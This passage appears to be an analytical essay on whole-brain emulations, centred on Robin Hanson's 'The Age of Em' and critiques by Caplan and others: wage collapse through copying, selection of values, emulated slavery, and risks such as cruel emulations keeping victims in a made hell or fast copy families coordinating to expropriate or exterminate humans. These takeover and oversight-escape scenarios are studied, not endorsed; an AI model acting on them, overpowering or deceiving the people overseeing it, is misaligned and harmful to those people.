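An unfriendly AI would probably have no interest in suffering and would simply kill people who were in its way. Some humans do want others to suffer, however, so a cruel emulation with enough power might keep its victims alive. People have made this argument since at least the early 1990s. If it is right, emulation could be the greater risk even if it were less likely to end in disaster, because its worst outcome would be so much worse. The commenter with the devout ancestors recalls preachers who seemed "suspiciously gleeful about the existence of Hell", and is sure that at least one living person would lovingly recreate it if he could.

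To deliberately create a hell for the whole world, an emulation would have to gain control of everyone, keep that control against all the other emulations, and go on wanting the hell. Real tyrants commit much of their cruelty to stay in power, so a ruler whom nobody could challenge would have less reason to be cruel. A deliberate, worldwide hell therefore looks very unlikely, but nobody has a good way to estimate how unlikely. Dai himself says that people can judge how likely this is only by intuitions that seem extremely unreliable.

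Designed AI doesn't entirely avoid the problem. An AI that engineers have almost succeeded in making friendly has a reason to keep people alive, which an indifferent AI lacks. If it valued human survival but had no concept of freedom, it might keep everyone safe in conditions they hated. A cruel person could also give orders to an obedient AI. The argument therefore favours designed AI most clearly when the AI is either completely indifferent to people or properly aligned with them, and much less clearly in between.

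### Private machines

Torturing one emulation would take far less power than torturing everyone. An ordinary living person could do it with a stolen copy and a computer that nobody inspects. At a thousand times human speed, the copy would live through more than five years in a single weekend, and the owner could then start again from the same saved state. If emulations are conscious, this would be among the worst things one person could do to another. With millions of suitable machines in private hands, it seems almost certain that somebody would do it unless copies were extremely hard to steal.

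Choosing kind people to scan would not help, because the person scanned is the victim. Laws might help, but emulations on private servers could not rise up, so a critic of uploadism expects the law to drift towards the interests of those who can still put pressure on a government.

By contrast, Dearnaley argues that a technically advanced society cannot safely have an oppressed class, because even a few skilled and angry people can do massive damage. But as a reader pointed out, an owner can power down an emulation that makes trouble, or copy it less often. Dearnaley's argument is stronger for emulations that run power stations than for one held captive on a computer in somebody's basement.

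The proponent of uploadism thinks his critic is asking for too much certainty, since nobody can predict such a society in detail and many people would work on a plan for it once uploading looked practical. They probably would, but they would face some unpleasant choices. A ban on running existing people without their consent would cover stolen copies but leave an owner free to create new people to bully. Regular inspection of private hardware would protect more victims, but inspectors who could search every machine for prisoners might also be able to read the minds of emulations that lived there willingly.

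### A million years without a fatal mistake

Even a kind emulation might destroy everyone by accident. In a debate on whether to support research into uploading, one critic imagined the nicest possible human, given superhuman abilities and run for millions of subjective years. Sooner or later, this emulation might misjudge a physics experiment. Or it might grow bored with people who, to it, seemed to say one word a week, and decide that everybody would be better off merged into a single mind. The critic still thought emulations safer than an AI trained by machine learning, but greatly preferred a moratorium to either.

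If an emulation's chance of making a fatal mistake is *p* in every subjective year, its chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were one in 100,000, a figure invented for illustration, the emulation would have a 99 per cent chance of getting through its first thousand years, but less than one chance in 20,000 of getting through a million.

The reply was that a vastly more capable mind would also be much better at foreseeing dangers and at moral reflection, so *p* would fall over time. If it started at one in 100,000 and halved every thousand years, the total risk over all future time would be only about 2 per cent. The critic answered that emulations would still be human, and even the most intelligent humans make mistakes. This doesn't show that the rate of fatal mistakes would stop falling. A better reason for concern is that an emulation with growing powers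 would probably attempt more dangerous things, such as rearranging solar systems, where its errors could be worse however careful it was.

The critic also expected the disaster within years of ordinary time, which would require the emulation to run extremely fast. To hear normal speech at one word per subjective week, it would have to run about one and a half million times faster than a person. At the thousandfold speed in Salamon's example, each word would take six or seven subjective minutes, and a million subjective years would last a thousand calendar years, so people would have much longer to notice that something was going wrong.

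The defender of emulation added that if even this was unlikely to succeed, alignment looked hopeless and a temporary pause would only postpone the end. The critic accepted that the pause should last indefinitely, or until there was worldwide agreement to proceed despite the remaining risk.

The defender also suggested uploading and enhancing several people, so that no single set of values would dominate. This could also reduce accidents. If a dangerous experiment needed the approval of two emulations, and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of overlooking a fatal flaw, the chance that both would overlook it would be one in a million. Two copies of the same physicist would give less protection, because they would tend to overlook the same things. And if any emulation could run the experiment without asking the others, each additional emulation would add another chance of a mistake.

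## How Hanson expects copying to change wages and values

A cruel or careless emulation endangers everyone only if it is very powerful. Hanson mostly writes about a world with billions of emulations, few of which have much power because they all have to earn a living. He is trying to predict this world and doesn't recommend it. He assumes that emulations are cheap and then applies ordinary economics, starting with what a single emulated worker would agree to.

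### A lawyer agrees to a copy

To isolate the economics, Hanson assumes that his contract lawyer doesn't care whether the world contains more people like her, and that somebody else offers to pay for the copy. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start with none of these. Whether she agrees to be copied then depends only on what the copy could earn.

The copy can start in debt, so it needs no savings. Let *w* be the yearly pay it expects, *m* the lowest income at which it would be glad to exist, *D* the debt for its computer and *r* the interest rate. The lawyer accepts if *w* − *rD* is at least *m*. Suppose that pay is $100,000, that the copy needs $30,000 for its running costs and a tolerable life, and that interest is 10 per cent. (The numbers here and in the next example are invented.) The copy could then owe up to $700,000, so a lender can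 profit by paying for any computer that costs less than that.

Each new copy lowers pay a little, and copying stops only when pay reaches the lowest income that any capable lawyer will accept. An emulation that refuses to make copies doesn't protect its own pay, because copies of somebody else will do the work for less. Hanson's argument requires only a few lawyers willing to be copied at that income, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep pay high.

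To see how far pay might fall, suppose a thousand human lawyers each earn $100,000 a year, and the computer, energy and cooling for an emulated lawyer cost $5,000 a year. Suppose also that clients hire four times as many lawyers whenever the price halves, and that companies scan four lawyers one after another, each willing to work for less than the one before.

| Most willing emulated lawyer | Yearly pay per lawyer | Lawyers at work | Total pay |
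|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | $100,000 | 1,000 | $100 million |
| Ada | $50,000 | 4,000 | $200 million |
| Ben | $20,000 | 25,000 | $500 million |
| Chloe | $10,000 | 100,000 | $1 billion |
| Dev | $5,000 | 400,000 | $2 billion |

Ada's copies drive out the human lawyers who won't work for $50,000. Ben's copies then drive out Ada's, and so on, until nearly all of the 400,000 lawyers are copies of Dev, who is content to cover his running costs. Pay can't fall below $5,000, because a copy that earned less could not pay for its electricity.

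In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) predicts a slightly less extreme outcome. He estimates that once companies have scanned about a thousand people who compete for jobs, and have found about a thousand useful small adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, or $5,000 to $20,000 in the example. These emulations would be poor but need not be hungry or in pain, since a pleasant virtual office is cheap.

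Pay would fall more slowly in some trades. Hanson expects programmers to lose their jobs before janitors do, because early emulations would lack good bodies. People also learn most jobs by watching colleagues, and a fast emulation can't speed up this learning while most of its colleagues are human. A large family of copies might have too narrow a range of ideas for creative work, although clients might like contract lawyers who are all equally reliable. These obstacles would delay the fall in pay but not prevent it, because a lender would finance copies to learn any trade that paid well enough to cover the cost of training.

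### Lower pay and a bigger economy

In the example, pay per lawyer falls by 95 per cent while total pay rises twentyfold. When a questioner doubted that wages could fall in a booming economy, Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, replied that the population grows much faster than wages fall, so the whole economy grows.

Dev's copies have nothing left after paying for their computers, so most of the gain goes to the clients. They get far more legal work at a twentieth of the price, which is worth about $1.9 billion a year to them if demand behaves as assumed. The human lawyers lose at most $100 million, so they could in principle receive full compensation, though nothing in the model ensures this. Hanson adds that Dev may not see his copies' poverty as a loss, because he preferred many poor copies to one rich one, much as parents prefer the expense of children to a life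 of leisure.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, models a whole economy in this way. Output *Y* depends on general technology *A*, labour *L*, ordinary computers *M* and all other capital *K*:

Y = A · Lᵅ · Kᵝ · Mᵞ

The exponents measure how strongly each input affects output. If α is 0.25, 1 per cent more labour gives about 0.25 per cent more output. Labour includes human workers and any machines intelligent enough to replace them, whether emulations or designed AI. While such machines are too expensive, nobody builds them, and wages rise with output per person. Once they are cheap enough, investors build as many as are profitable. Wages then fall with the price of computers, because employers won't pay a person more than the cost of a machine that can do the same job.

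Let *a* be the yearly growth of general technology, *n* the growth of the human population and *c* the rate at which computer prices fall. The economy's steady growth rate is then

- before machines replace workers: (a + αn + γc) / (1 − β − γ)
- afterwards: (a + (α + γ)c) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson uses what he considers cautious values: 0.25 for α, 0.5 for β, 0.02 for γ, 1 per cent for *a* and 1.5 per cent for *n*. Computer prices halve every two years, which makes *c* about 35 per cent. After the change, annual growth rises from 4.3 per cent to 45 per cent, so the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Growth speeds up partly because the workforce now expands as computers get cheaper, rather than as people have children. The denominator also shrinks from 0.48 to 0.23, because a growing economy can now produce labour too.

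The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If Hanson raises the exponents by a fifth, the doubling time drops below six months. If he reserves a small share of the work for humans, because some customers want a human to serve them, the doubling time lengthens to 27 months. If computer prices stopped falling after the change, his formula gives growth of about 4.3 per cent, the same as before the change.

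### From eighteen months to a few weeks

The forecast that the economy would double every few weeks or months comes from two other arguments in *The Age of Em*. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes both in a critique for Econlib (2016). One is about how fast factories could copy themselves. Special 3D printers can make about half of their own components in three days. Such a printer could reproduce itself in about a week if the other half took equally long, or in about five weeks if it took ten times as long. At present, an economy that doubled its machines this quickly would run out of people to use them, but with emulations, factories could make the workers too. Hanson attributes the faster growth mainly to this ability to make workers, and says that emulations' thinking speed should add little.

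The other argument extends a historical pattern. In a talk called *The Age of Em*, like his book, Hanson says that the economy doubled about every quarter of a million years when people foraged, every thousand years when they farmed, and every 15 years since industry began. The economy therefore grew about 250 times faster under farming than under foraging, and about 67 times faster under industry than under farming. Another jump of either size would give a doubling time of roughly three to twelve weeks. The book uses this method to estimate a doubling time of between a week and a month, and Hanson settles on one month.

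Caplan finds the arguments "astoundingly weak" and would be amazed if emulations even doubled the growth rate. He points out that hundreds of bottlenecks slow real growth, from zoning rules to scarce natural resources, and that growth would have to wait for humans to do any essential task emulations did badly. The historical pattern is thin evidence, since it consists of two jumps. The bottlenecks are a more serious objection, because Hanson's own formal model includes something like them. Its exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70 per cent. For an economy to double every month just by building more workers and machines, land, metals and energy would have to hold it back much less than they do in the model.

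A more recent calculation suggests that fast copying would be profitable at first. *The AI Industrial Explosion* values a humanoid robot's nearly continuous work at $30 an hour, or about $260,000 a year. If the robot costs $30,000 to make, it pays for itself in about six weeks. But its owner can charge $30 an hour only while robots are scarce. If competition pushed the rate down to $3, a robot that still cost $30,000 would take more than a year to pay for itself. Falling pay would therefore slow the boom unless robots became cheaper at nearly the same rate.

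Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects instead that research productivity is falling sharply, so forecasts based on research speeding itself up are doubtful. This weakens Hanson's earlier model more than the monthly doubling in *The Age of Em*, which relies more on adding workers than on new ideas. The earlier model only works if someone keeps finding ways to make computers cheaper.

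Economists who study full automation mostly agree with Hanson that growth would speed up, but they are less sure about wages. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of such models, finds that fully automating production would greatly raise growth and reduce the share of output that goes to workers. Wages could rise or fall, since workers would get a smaller share of a much larger output. Hanson's prediction is firmer because he assumes a particular price for emulated workers. If anyone can add workers at $5,000 a year, nobody will pay $100,000 for the same work, though the human lawyers would keep their jobs if an emulation cost $200,000 a year to run.

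### Whose values spread

Hanson expects copying to continue even as wages fall to subsistence, though few people today would choose to work for so little, because the population of emulations would change. As pay fell, the emulations who kept making copies would be those who still thought life worth living on such terms, and their copies would begin with the same opinion. Before long, most emulations would descend from the few early ones who placed the most value on life even when it was hard.

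Something similar can happen among ordinary people, but much more slowly. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States that averaged nine children per family for a century. They had to raise each child, and children pick up values from many people besides their parents. An emulated family could grow as fast as factories made computers, and every new member would be a trained adult who agreed with the original about almost everything.

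Lenders would speed this up further by looking ahead. Suppose a bank can finance copies of either of two equally good lawyers, one of whom needs $20,000 a year and the other $8,000. If the bank expects pay to fall to $15,000, it will choose the second lawyer, because only that lawyer's copies would still be working and repaying their loans. Hanson therefore expects lenders to look for capable people with "extreme and pliable" values. Ability still counts, because copies compete on pay for each piece of work. A lawyer who drafts twice as many contracts in the same computing time can charge twice as much for that time.

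Hanson argues that, in the long run, selection favours whatever brings a line of copies the highest return on all its investments, including investments in skills and rest. Emulations who were reluctant to copy themselves would fall behind, but those who copied themselves indiscriminately would waste money on copies that couldn't earn enough to support themselves. Emulations would keep taking holidays only if the time off made them more productive.

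Small differences in return can become large if they last. Suppose two copy families start with equal wealth, and one's grows by 10 per cent a period while the other's grows by 9 per cent. After 500 periods, the first family has about 96 times as much as the second, since (1.10/1.09)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 96, and holds about 99 per cent of their combined wealth.

However, there may not be time for this. In an economy that doubles every month, a family that keeps pace grows by 10 per cent in about four days, so 500 periods would take nearly six years. Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two. In two years the faster family would gain about fivefold, a large gain but not enough to eliminate the slower one. If values are to change as drastically as Hanson predicts, most of the change must come from larger differences, such as who is willing to make copies at all and whom lenders choose.

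### Copies that expect to end

Hanson expects attitudes to death to change as well. Suppose a copy costs $1,000 to make and has one chance in ten of earning $20,000. If it fails, it runs out of money and loses its computer. A person who thinks of each failure as a death would probably refuse. But Hanson imagines others who would mind it no more than forgetting a party where they got drunk. Somebody like that could make a hundred copies for $100,000, expect to earn $200,000 and then make more copies.

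Hanson concludes that selection favours valuing short-term results roughly by the logarithm of wealth, which means treating a halving as just as bad as a doubling is good. A family with these values would happily risk many single copies but would be careful with its whole fortune. A more reckless family could ruin itself, even on bets that are favourable on average. Suppose it repeatedly stakes everything it owns on a bet that is equally likely to multiply its wealth by 1.8 or to halve it. The average result is a gain of 15 per cent, but one win followed by one loss leaves the family with 90 per cent of what it had. If it keeps betting, it will almost certainly end up with next to nothing.

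In the 2012 talk, Hanson gives the example of a plumber who seems to work only two hours a day. Each morning, a thousand copies of him each do a two-hour job. Then all but one end, and the remaining copy takes the rest of the day off. He remembers a life of leisure, but if he is awake for 16 hours a day, the copies together spend more than 99 per cent of their waking time working. *The Age of Em* predicts that short-lived copies would do most of the work in an emulation economy. If so, employers would have a strong reason to prefer people who can calmly face the end of such a copy.

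### Whether selfishness would spread

In Hanson's model, such fierce competition favours thrift and hard work, which are different from selfishness. An emulation that spends money on its own comfort has less to invest than a more frugal rival, so ordinary, self-indulgent selfishness is a disadvantage. Hanson expects typical emulations to work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience. He also expects them to be conscientious, agreeable and often religious, because he thinks such people are more productive. That inference is fairly weak, since the traits that make an employee productive today may not do the same for an emulation with a million copies.

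Loyalty to one's copy family should also spread, because a copy that gives up its savings, or even its existence, for a good family investment leaves the whole family wealthier. Hanson suggests that lenders might reinforce this loyalty by lending to a family as a unit, or by refusing everyone in it if one member deliberately defaulted. Members would then have good reason to keep one another honest. Such loyalty can harm people outside the family even when every member is personally unselfish. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects favouritism within copy families to be a worse problem than ordinary nepotism, and to need strong rules against it.

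What the model implies about outsiders depends on what kindness costs. Suppose a family earns 10 per cent a period but gives a tenth of its earnings to strangers who can never repay it. Its wealth then grows by 9 per cent, and over 500 periods it loses by the same factor of 96 as before. Kindness that pays for itself is safe. A family with a name for fair dealing may find customers and lenders more easily, and sparing outsiders a harm costs nothing if the harm would have brought no profit. So selection works against expensive generosity towards people who have nothing to offer in return, and it doesn't favour cruelty. (A generous family could also save now and plan to give later, but if it postpones the gift forever, outsiders are no better off.)

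Caplan thinks docility is the more likely result, because employers who can choose a tiny sample of humanity would pick humble workaholics who serve without complaint. He considers such emulations no serious threat. Hanson partly agrees. He told Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that large organisations already reward people who do as they are told. He expects this to continue among emulations, with a few hundred human types supplying most of the world's labour. But docile workers are harmless only if their instructions are. If an employer wants a city's electricity cut off, a docile emulation may be more likely to do it than a stubborn one with a conscience.

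### What the forecast takes for granted

Wages could fall sharply even without competition among copy families. Suppose Dev's family were the only one with emulated lawyers. With the clients in the example, it would make the most profit by charging $10,000 per lawyer, twice the running cost. Pay would still fall by 90 per cent, but the family would earn $500 million a year above its costs. A monopoly could charge much more if clients were less sensitive to price. Free entry therefore affects who gets rich at least as much as it affects whether pay falls. Free entry could easily be absent at the start, and Hanson suggests that billions of copies of the first few dozen emulations might fill almost every kind of job.

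Competition matters more for values. A family with large profits and no rivals can be generous, lazy or cruel without losing its position. The pressure towards thrift is strong only where another family is ready to take the work.

Hanson also assumes weak regulation, mainly because economists can predict unregulated markets more easily. He told Fitch that this is like looking for lost keys under the lamppost. A government could limit copying or tax it. In the example, a tax of $5,000 a year on each copy would keep pay from falling below $10,000. But work would move to countries without the tax, and owners could run untaxed copies in secret. Hanson thinks that only strong worldwide coordination, with a great deal of surveillance, could stop wages from falling.

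Hanson's most doubtful assumption, made in *The Age of Em*, is that designed AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrive. In a footnote to the 1994 essay, he guessed that the computers of the time might already be fast enough to run a slow AI contract lawyer, if anyone knew how to write the software. Language models now draft contracts, while nobody has emulated even a worm. If designed AI can do everything an emulation can for less money, employers won't hire emulations and lenders won't finance them. Wages may still collapse in that case, but they will no longer determine which human values spread.

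Hanson replies in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that old technologies often survive beside new ones for a long time, as wood has beside steel, especially when people use them for many purposes. Human brains have so far been disadvantaged because their hardware doesn't improve. Emulations would run on the same hardware as other software, so they might win back jobs that people had lost to computers. He also thinks that brains are unusually well integrated, while engineers build software from separate modules that age badly. The main threat he considers to this scenario is a single team suddenly inventing a general AI, which he thinks very unlikely.

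This reply overlooks the simpler possibility that many companies could gradually improve designed AI until it did nearly all mental work, and could do so decades before anyone emulated a person. Language models also fit his description of software rather badly, since a single trained network can handle law, programming and conversation. Hanson's best remaining point is that his scenario would still be relevant if emulations earned only 10 per cent of the world's income.

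### Hanson's odds

Hanson puts the odds that his forecast is completely accurate at less than one in a thousand, according to Fitch. In the book, he claims only that his analysis should usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions hold. Without that condition, the figure is at least 5 per cent in his own later quotation of the book, but Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes it as 10 per cent.

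In the blog post, he raised the unconditional figure to 80 per cent and offered to bet at even odds. He later returned to the subject in *The Age of EM* (Hanson, 2026), a talk at a Foresight Institute meeting in Puerto Rico that used his book's full title.

The bet would be hard to settle. Hanson predicts that emulations will earn more than X per cent of world income at some time within D doublings of the economy, and that his book will be a useful guide to that period, but he doesn't give values for X and D. He also starts counting only when an emulation becomes as cheap as the median human worker. He calls the 80 per cent figure unconditional, but it seems to assume that emulations will become that cheap.

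## How Hanson expects emulations to treat humans and one another

Emulations earning a subsistence wage would endanger nobody as long as they obeyed the law and paid their debts. Hanson thinks most of them would do so, at least for a while, and that humans could live comfortably beside them. His reasons depend on the society he predicts in *The Age of Em*, where he applies findings about people today to people who can copy themselves.

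### A society of copy families

Copies of the best workers in a trade can fill every job in it, so Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of a few exceptional people. In his review of the book on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines a bar where the customers and the bartender are all copies of Elon Musk, so the bartender knows what everyone drinks. A copied airline pilot who walks in has already met hundreds of Musks and knows what they like to talk about.

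People who knew one another this well would find some ordinary frauds difficult. If one copy cheated a customer, other customers could look up what he did and be wary of his whole family. But Hanson warned in his 1994 essay that emulations might fully control their faces, which would make lies harder to spot, and that someone could torture an emulation without leaving physical evidence.

Much of the work would go to copies that exist for a single task. In research on tiredness, mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent a minute during work and recovers by about 1 per cent a minute during rest, so people do best with a break every hour or two. Hanson infers that many tasks, and the copies that do them, would last about an hour. In one of Alexander's examples, a hospital saves a copy of a surgeon when she is well rested. Whenever the working copy gets tired, the hospital deletes it and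 starts again from the saved one. The research supports Hanson's estimate of an hour, but it doesn't show that people would accept being deleted afterwards. He bases that claim on his argument about whose values spread.

Prison would do little to deter a copy with an hour to live. Hanson suggested in 1994 that the law could hold every copy in a family responsible for what any one of them does, using fines where possible, and that families could insure themselves against this. In the book, he treats the copy family as a natural unit for lending, legal liability and political representation. Suppose a copied accountant steals a million dollars in her last ten minutes and sends it to another copy of herself. If the family has to repay the money, its members have a strong reason to watch one another. Employers are already legally liable for much of what their staff do at work, for a similar reason.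 But the rule also makes innocent copies pay, and it gives the family a reason to hide any theft the police haven't noticed.

Emulations would also differ in speed. Running ten times as fast takes about ten times as much computing, so the fastest would be those whose work justified the expense. Hanson wrote that some might be "gods" in comparison to others. Retired emulations would be the slowest. In another of Alexander's examples, it costs $100 a year to run an emulation at human speed, and a retired worker has saved only $10. She slows down to a thousandth of human speed, which costs ten cents a year, and lives indefinitely on the 1 per cent interest from her savings. However, she is almost helpless, because workers running at a thousand times human speed live through nearly two months while she makes a five-second remark.

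Ordinary humans would be in much the same position as these retired emulations. Hardly any could earn a living by working, but they would begin the era owning all the land, shares and patents. Hanson expects most of them to live on their investments, far from the emulations' cities.

### The short and the tall

In 1994 Hanson argued that rich owners who do no work and can't defend themselves may be safer than they look, because many groups could overpower the rest of society if their members acted together, yet they rarely try. He gave the example of short people revolting tonight and killing all the tall people. The short people would lose some of their best friends, and they would have to worry that blond people might be next and that nobody could say where the killing would end. Hanson makes the same comparison with children, who could one day seize power, refuse to repay their student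 loans and stop paying for their parents' pensions.

Hanson thinks violence is more common between groups that live apart or have separate cultures. He cites neighbouring nations that go to war, ethnic minorities that revolt against another group's government, and slaves and other segregated classes that rebel. He therefore advises humans to let emulations live and work among them, and to lend and sell to emulations through the same institutions that humans use with one another. He thinks it would be unwise to banish emulations to space or the sea, tax them especially heavily, or own them as software or slaves.

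In *The Age of Em*, Hanson applies the argument to property. Workers today don't kill pensioners and take their savings, partly because this would threaten the legal and financial system everybody relies on, and partly because workers have retired friends and relatives. Emulations that used the same banks and courts as humans might not kill or rob them, for the same reasons. Retired emulations would strengthen the argument, since a law that let faster minds rob slower ones would threaten them too. Hanson calls this outcome "a reasonable hope", in a passage that Bryan Caplan quotes in his Econlib criticism of the book.

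In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson discusses robots more generally, comparing a future with very capable ones to a foreign country where one plans to retire. A retiree has few skills to offer there, so she mostly needs the inhabitants to respect her property. Hanson argues that she needn't care much what they want if they get it by trading on agreed terms. He adds that the robots should keep the peace with humans by the same law that they use among themselves. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes this condition with approval.

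If Hanson is right, whether emulations are selfish matters much less than his critics think. Selfish emulations are tolerable, but only if they would lose more than they could gain by breaking the law. They couldn't easily abolish a law that also protected their own savings, but they could repeal a separate law protecting human property without affecting anything else.

### A thousand times faster and easy to copy

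The comparison with height is weaker than it looks, because height varies gradually and a short man who helps to kill the tall can't be sure where his neighbours will set the next cutoff. The line between humans and emulations is much clearer. An emulation could vote to confiscate the property of everyone with a biological body, confident that he would never have one again. His best reason to hesitate is that retired emulations, like humans, are slow and idle, but a copy family could rob humans and still protect its own retired members.

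Emulations would also find it easier to act together. Short people who wanted a revolt would have to find one another among billions of strangers, any of whom might tell the police. If a few hundred copy families made up most of the population, each with a representative whom its members trusted, a few hundred people could plan the revolt in one meeting. (Shulman thinks some of these families would cooperate far more closely than any human group.)

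Friendship would protect humans less as emulations got faster. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation would wait nearly 17 hours for a human friend who took a minute to answer. An emulated mother might wait that long for her own daughter, but it is hard to see why a copy of her would do the same five hundred subjective years later. Distance would weaken these ties further. Hanson advises integration, yet he expects most humans to live far from the emulations' cities, and fast emulations would hate to travel because an hour's flight would seem to them to take forty days. Humans and emulations would then live apart and have separate cultures, and Hanson says groups tend to fight under those conditions.

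A shared law would also have to work for minds that run at very different speeds. Suppose a court gives every owner thirty days to contest a claim on her shares. If the court counts the days as its fast emulated judges experience them, a human owner has 43 minutes. She could hire an emulated lawyer to answer in time, but she could not check his answer before he sent it.

Emulations would have more to gain from robbing humans than short people have from robbing tall people, because tall people don't own most of the world, while humans would own nearly all of it at first. Hanson's way of making humans better off also requires emulations to spend a large share of their pay on repaying loans from firms that humans own. For example, an emulation that earns $10,000 a year and spends $5,000 on its computer and $5,000 on its debt could afford to run a second copy if the debt disappeared.

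The temptation should shrink later. If humans spent much of their income while copy families reinvested theirs, the human share of all wealth might fall to a thousandth. Emulations would then risk their whole financial system by taking that share, and would gain only a thousandth of all wealth. Friendship therefore protects humans best at the start, until most of the friendships lapse and emulations' fear for the financial system becomes the stronger protection. Humans would be in most danger if friendship faded while they still owned a lot.

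Caplan objects that even a small risk adds up quickly. He calculates that if each generation of emulations has a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance in one human year is around 40 per cent. This assumes about a hundred generations a year, since 0.995¹⁰⁰ is about 0.61. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that Caplan had mistaken a reasonable hope for a guarantee, and that Hanson himself could say little about what would happen after the first year or two. Caplan responded by asking whether the calculation was wrong and, if so, why.

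Caplan's arithmetic is right, but nobody knows the true risk in each generation, and he assumes it stays the same. A legal system that had already lasted fifty generations would probably be safer over the next fifty. Still, the two economists don't seem very far apart on the result. After they debated the subject in October 2016, Caplan reported on Econlib that Hanson gave a 30 per cent chance of emulations exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant to say at most 30 per cent. His best guess could be much lower, but few people would willingly accept a risk that might be that high.

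The sociologist Steve Fuller suggested that humans' treatment of animals is a less encouraging precedent than their treatment of pensioners. Humans share ancestors with other primates and have often treated them badly, and emulations might come to find human needs as hard to understand as humans find those of other primates. Hanson replied that people identify more with their ancestors than with their descendants. Only about half of those who imagine entering a *Star Trek* transporter think the person who comes out would be them, he says, but nearly everyone who imagines coming out thinks they were the person who went in. Emulations would therefore be more likely to see humans as their own kind than humans would be to see emulations that way. He conceded that with enough change, emulations could eventually regard humans much as humans regard animals, even though the two could still talk to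 each other.

### Whether humans would treat emulations as slaves

Caplan (2016) expects a large majority of emulations to be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He doesn't expect them to rob anybody, since he thinks employers would pick docile ones. His argument that most would be slaves has five steps.

Caplan thinks most people wouldn't regard emulations as human, so the law wouldn't protect them. Humans would decide which brains to copy and how the copies lived, and could choose slavery out of self-interest. He argues that the only selfish reason to treat a worker better than a slave is that the owner doesn't know how much the worker can do. An owner who threatened to kill every slave below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill nine in ten. Copying would remove that uncertainty, because an owner could run a few dozen copies of one person under threat of death,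 see how much they managed, and punish every other copy that did less. Caplan sees no reason for human control to weaken later, since the emulations would be as docile as farm animals and treating them well would cost more as their number grew.

Sympathy might prevent this, and Caplan thinks it is the main reason there is so little slavery today. But in another Econlib post, he predicts that people would feel less for emulations than for mammals, and would treat them more like video-game characters. He cites episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which people stop caring about someone as soon as they learn that he is a machine. A reader answered with a short story about a human who feels terrible about hurting a household robot that shrieks and bleeds when damaged, but fiction is weak evidence either way.

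In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says he thinks most emulations would have complex jobs, for which ordinary debt would motivate them at least as well as slavery. He draws on the economics of past slavery. Full control, in which an owner forces particular actions through pain, worked for rowing galleys, mining silver and picking cotton because the work was simple. Owners gave domestic and skilled slaves more freedom, and slaves in southern US cities often paid their owners a fixed sum or a share of what they earned. Hanson also cites personality research in which docility is associated with neuroticism, a trait that tends to make workers less productive.

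Hanson also argues that slavery has rarely been the normal condition of workers. He says slaves made up about 10 per cent of the population in both the Roman Empire and the US South, and that about 0.3 per cent of people are slaves today. The economic historian Hansen (2016) objects in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that some of these historical claims are wrong. The figure for the South is too low, since the 1860 census counted almost four million slaves among about twelve million people in the slave states. The proportion of slaves in the past may also be a poor guide to how common slavery would be among emulations. Hanson points out that if the law allowed slavery and an owner enslaved even one productive emulation, its copies could fill every job in which slavery was profitable.

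Caplan replies that studies of motivation describe workers who can quit. For those who can't, he thinks terror works even on complex tasks, citing the Soviet nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed and quickly built a bomb. He says Soviet and Nazi labour camps had low output because their main purpose was to crush enemies. The scientists' success shows that frightened people can do excellent work. But Stalin also gave the successful ones prizes, cars and country houses, so we can't tell from this case how much the fear contributed.

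Hanson has two other arguments against widespread slavery. The first is that early scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned, he reasons in *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, either expect decent treatment as emulations or die against their will. This gives early companies a reason to make believable promises, but a company that bought the copies ten years later might not keep them. The second is that an owner would gain little by enslaving a worker who already accepts a subsistence wage. One reader of his slavery post calculated that if emulations earned only 0.1 per cent above their costs, watching them would use up the whole profit. But Hanson expects pay of up to four times those costs, and an owner who kept $15,000 of a $20,000 wage could easily pay for guards.

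The guards would probably have to be emulations too. In a comment on Caplan's argument, the investor and blogger Peter McCluskey wrote that if a human owner inspected the workers once a day, the workers would experience three or four years between inspections, about as long as the longest sea voyages. Their most senior managers might experience millennia. McCluskey expected a company under close human control to lose to one whose managers could decide for themselves. He thought those managers would have about as much reason to treat their staff well as human managers do, but he was less sure that they would care about humans.

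The most dangerous possibility for humans is that Caplan is right that emulations would be enslaved but wrong that they would be docile. They would then be a segregated class of slaves, which is one of Hanson's examples of a group that revolts, and they would think a thousand times faster than their masters. Even if most emulations were docile, a single rebellious copy family could multiply if it got hold of spare hardware.

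Caplan and Hanson disagree about how much of *The Age of Em* would be correct if Caplan were right. Caplan had claimed that at least 90 per cent of its details would be wrong. In Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, he tested this on five randomly chosen pages and judged them 80 per cent wrong. Hanson counted 63 per cent from the same details, and attributed half of that to Caplan's assumption that emulations would be almost literally robots, with no personality and no disagreements.

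### Workers with a reward switch

Alexander also fears for the emulations, but he thinks an employer could control them more than any slave owner has controlled slaves. The employer could aim the equivalent of a stimulant at one part of the brain, and might also control the part that produces pleasure. He expects such workers never to think, or want to think, about anything but their task.

Alexander sees these emulations as a step towards an "Ascended Economy", an idea he draws from the writer Nick Land. In such an economy, a company that makes batteries for electric cars might replace its workers with robots, then its inventor and chief executive with software. Banks that exist only to grow would replace its shareholders, and trucks that carry raw materials to other factories would replace its customers. The company would still grow, but nobody would benefit. Alexander sees almost no interesting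 difference between this and a world of drugged emulations.

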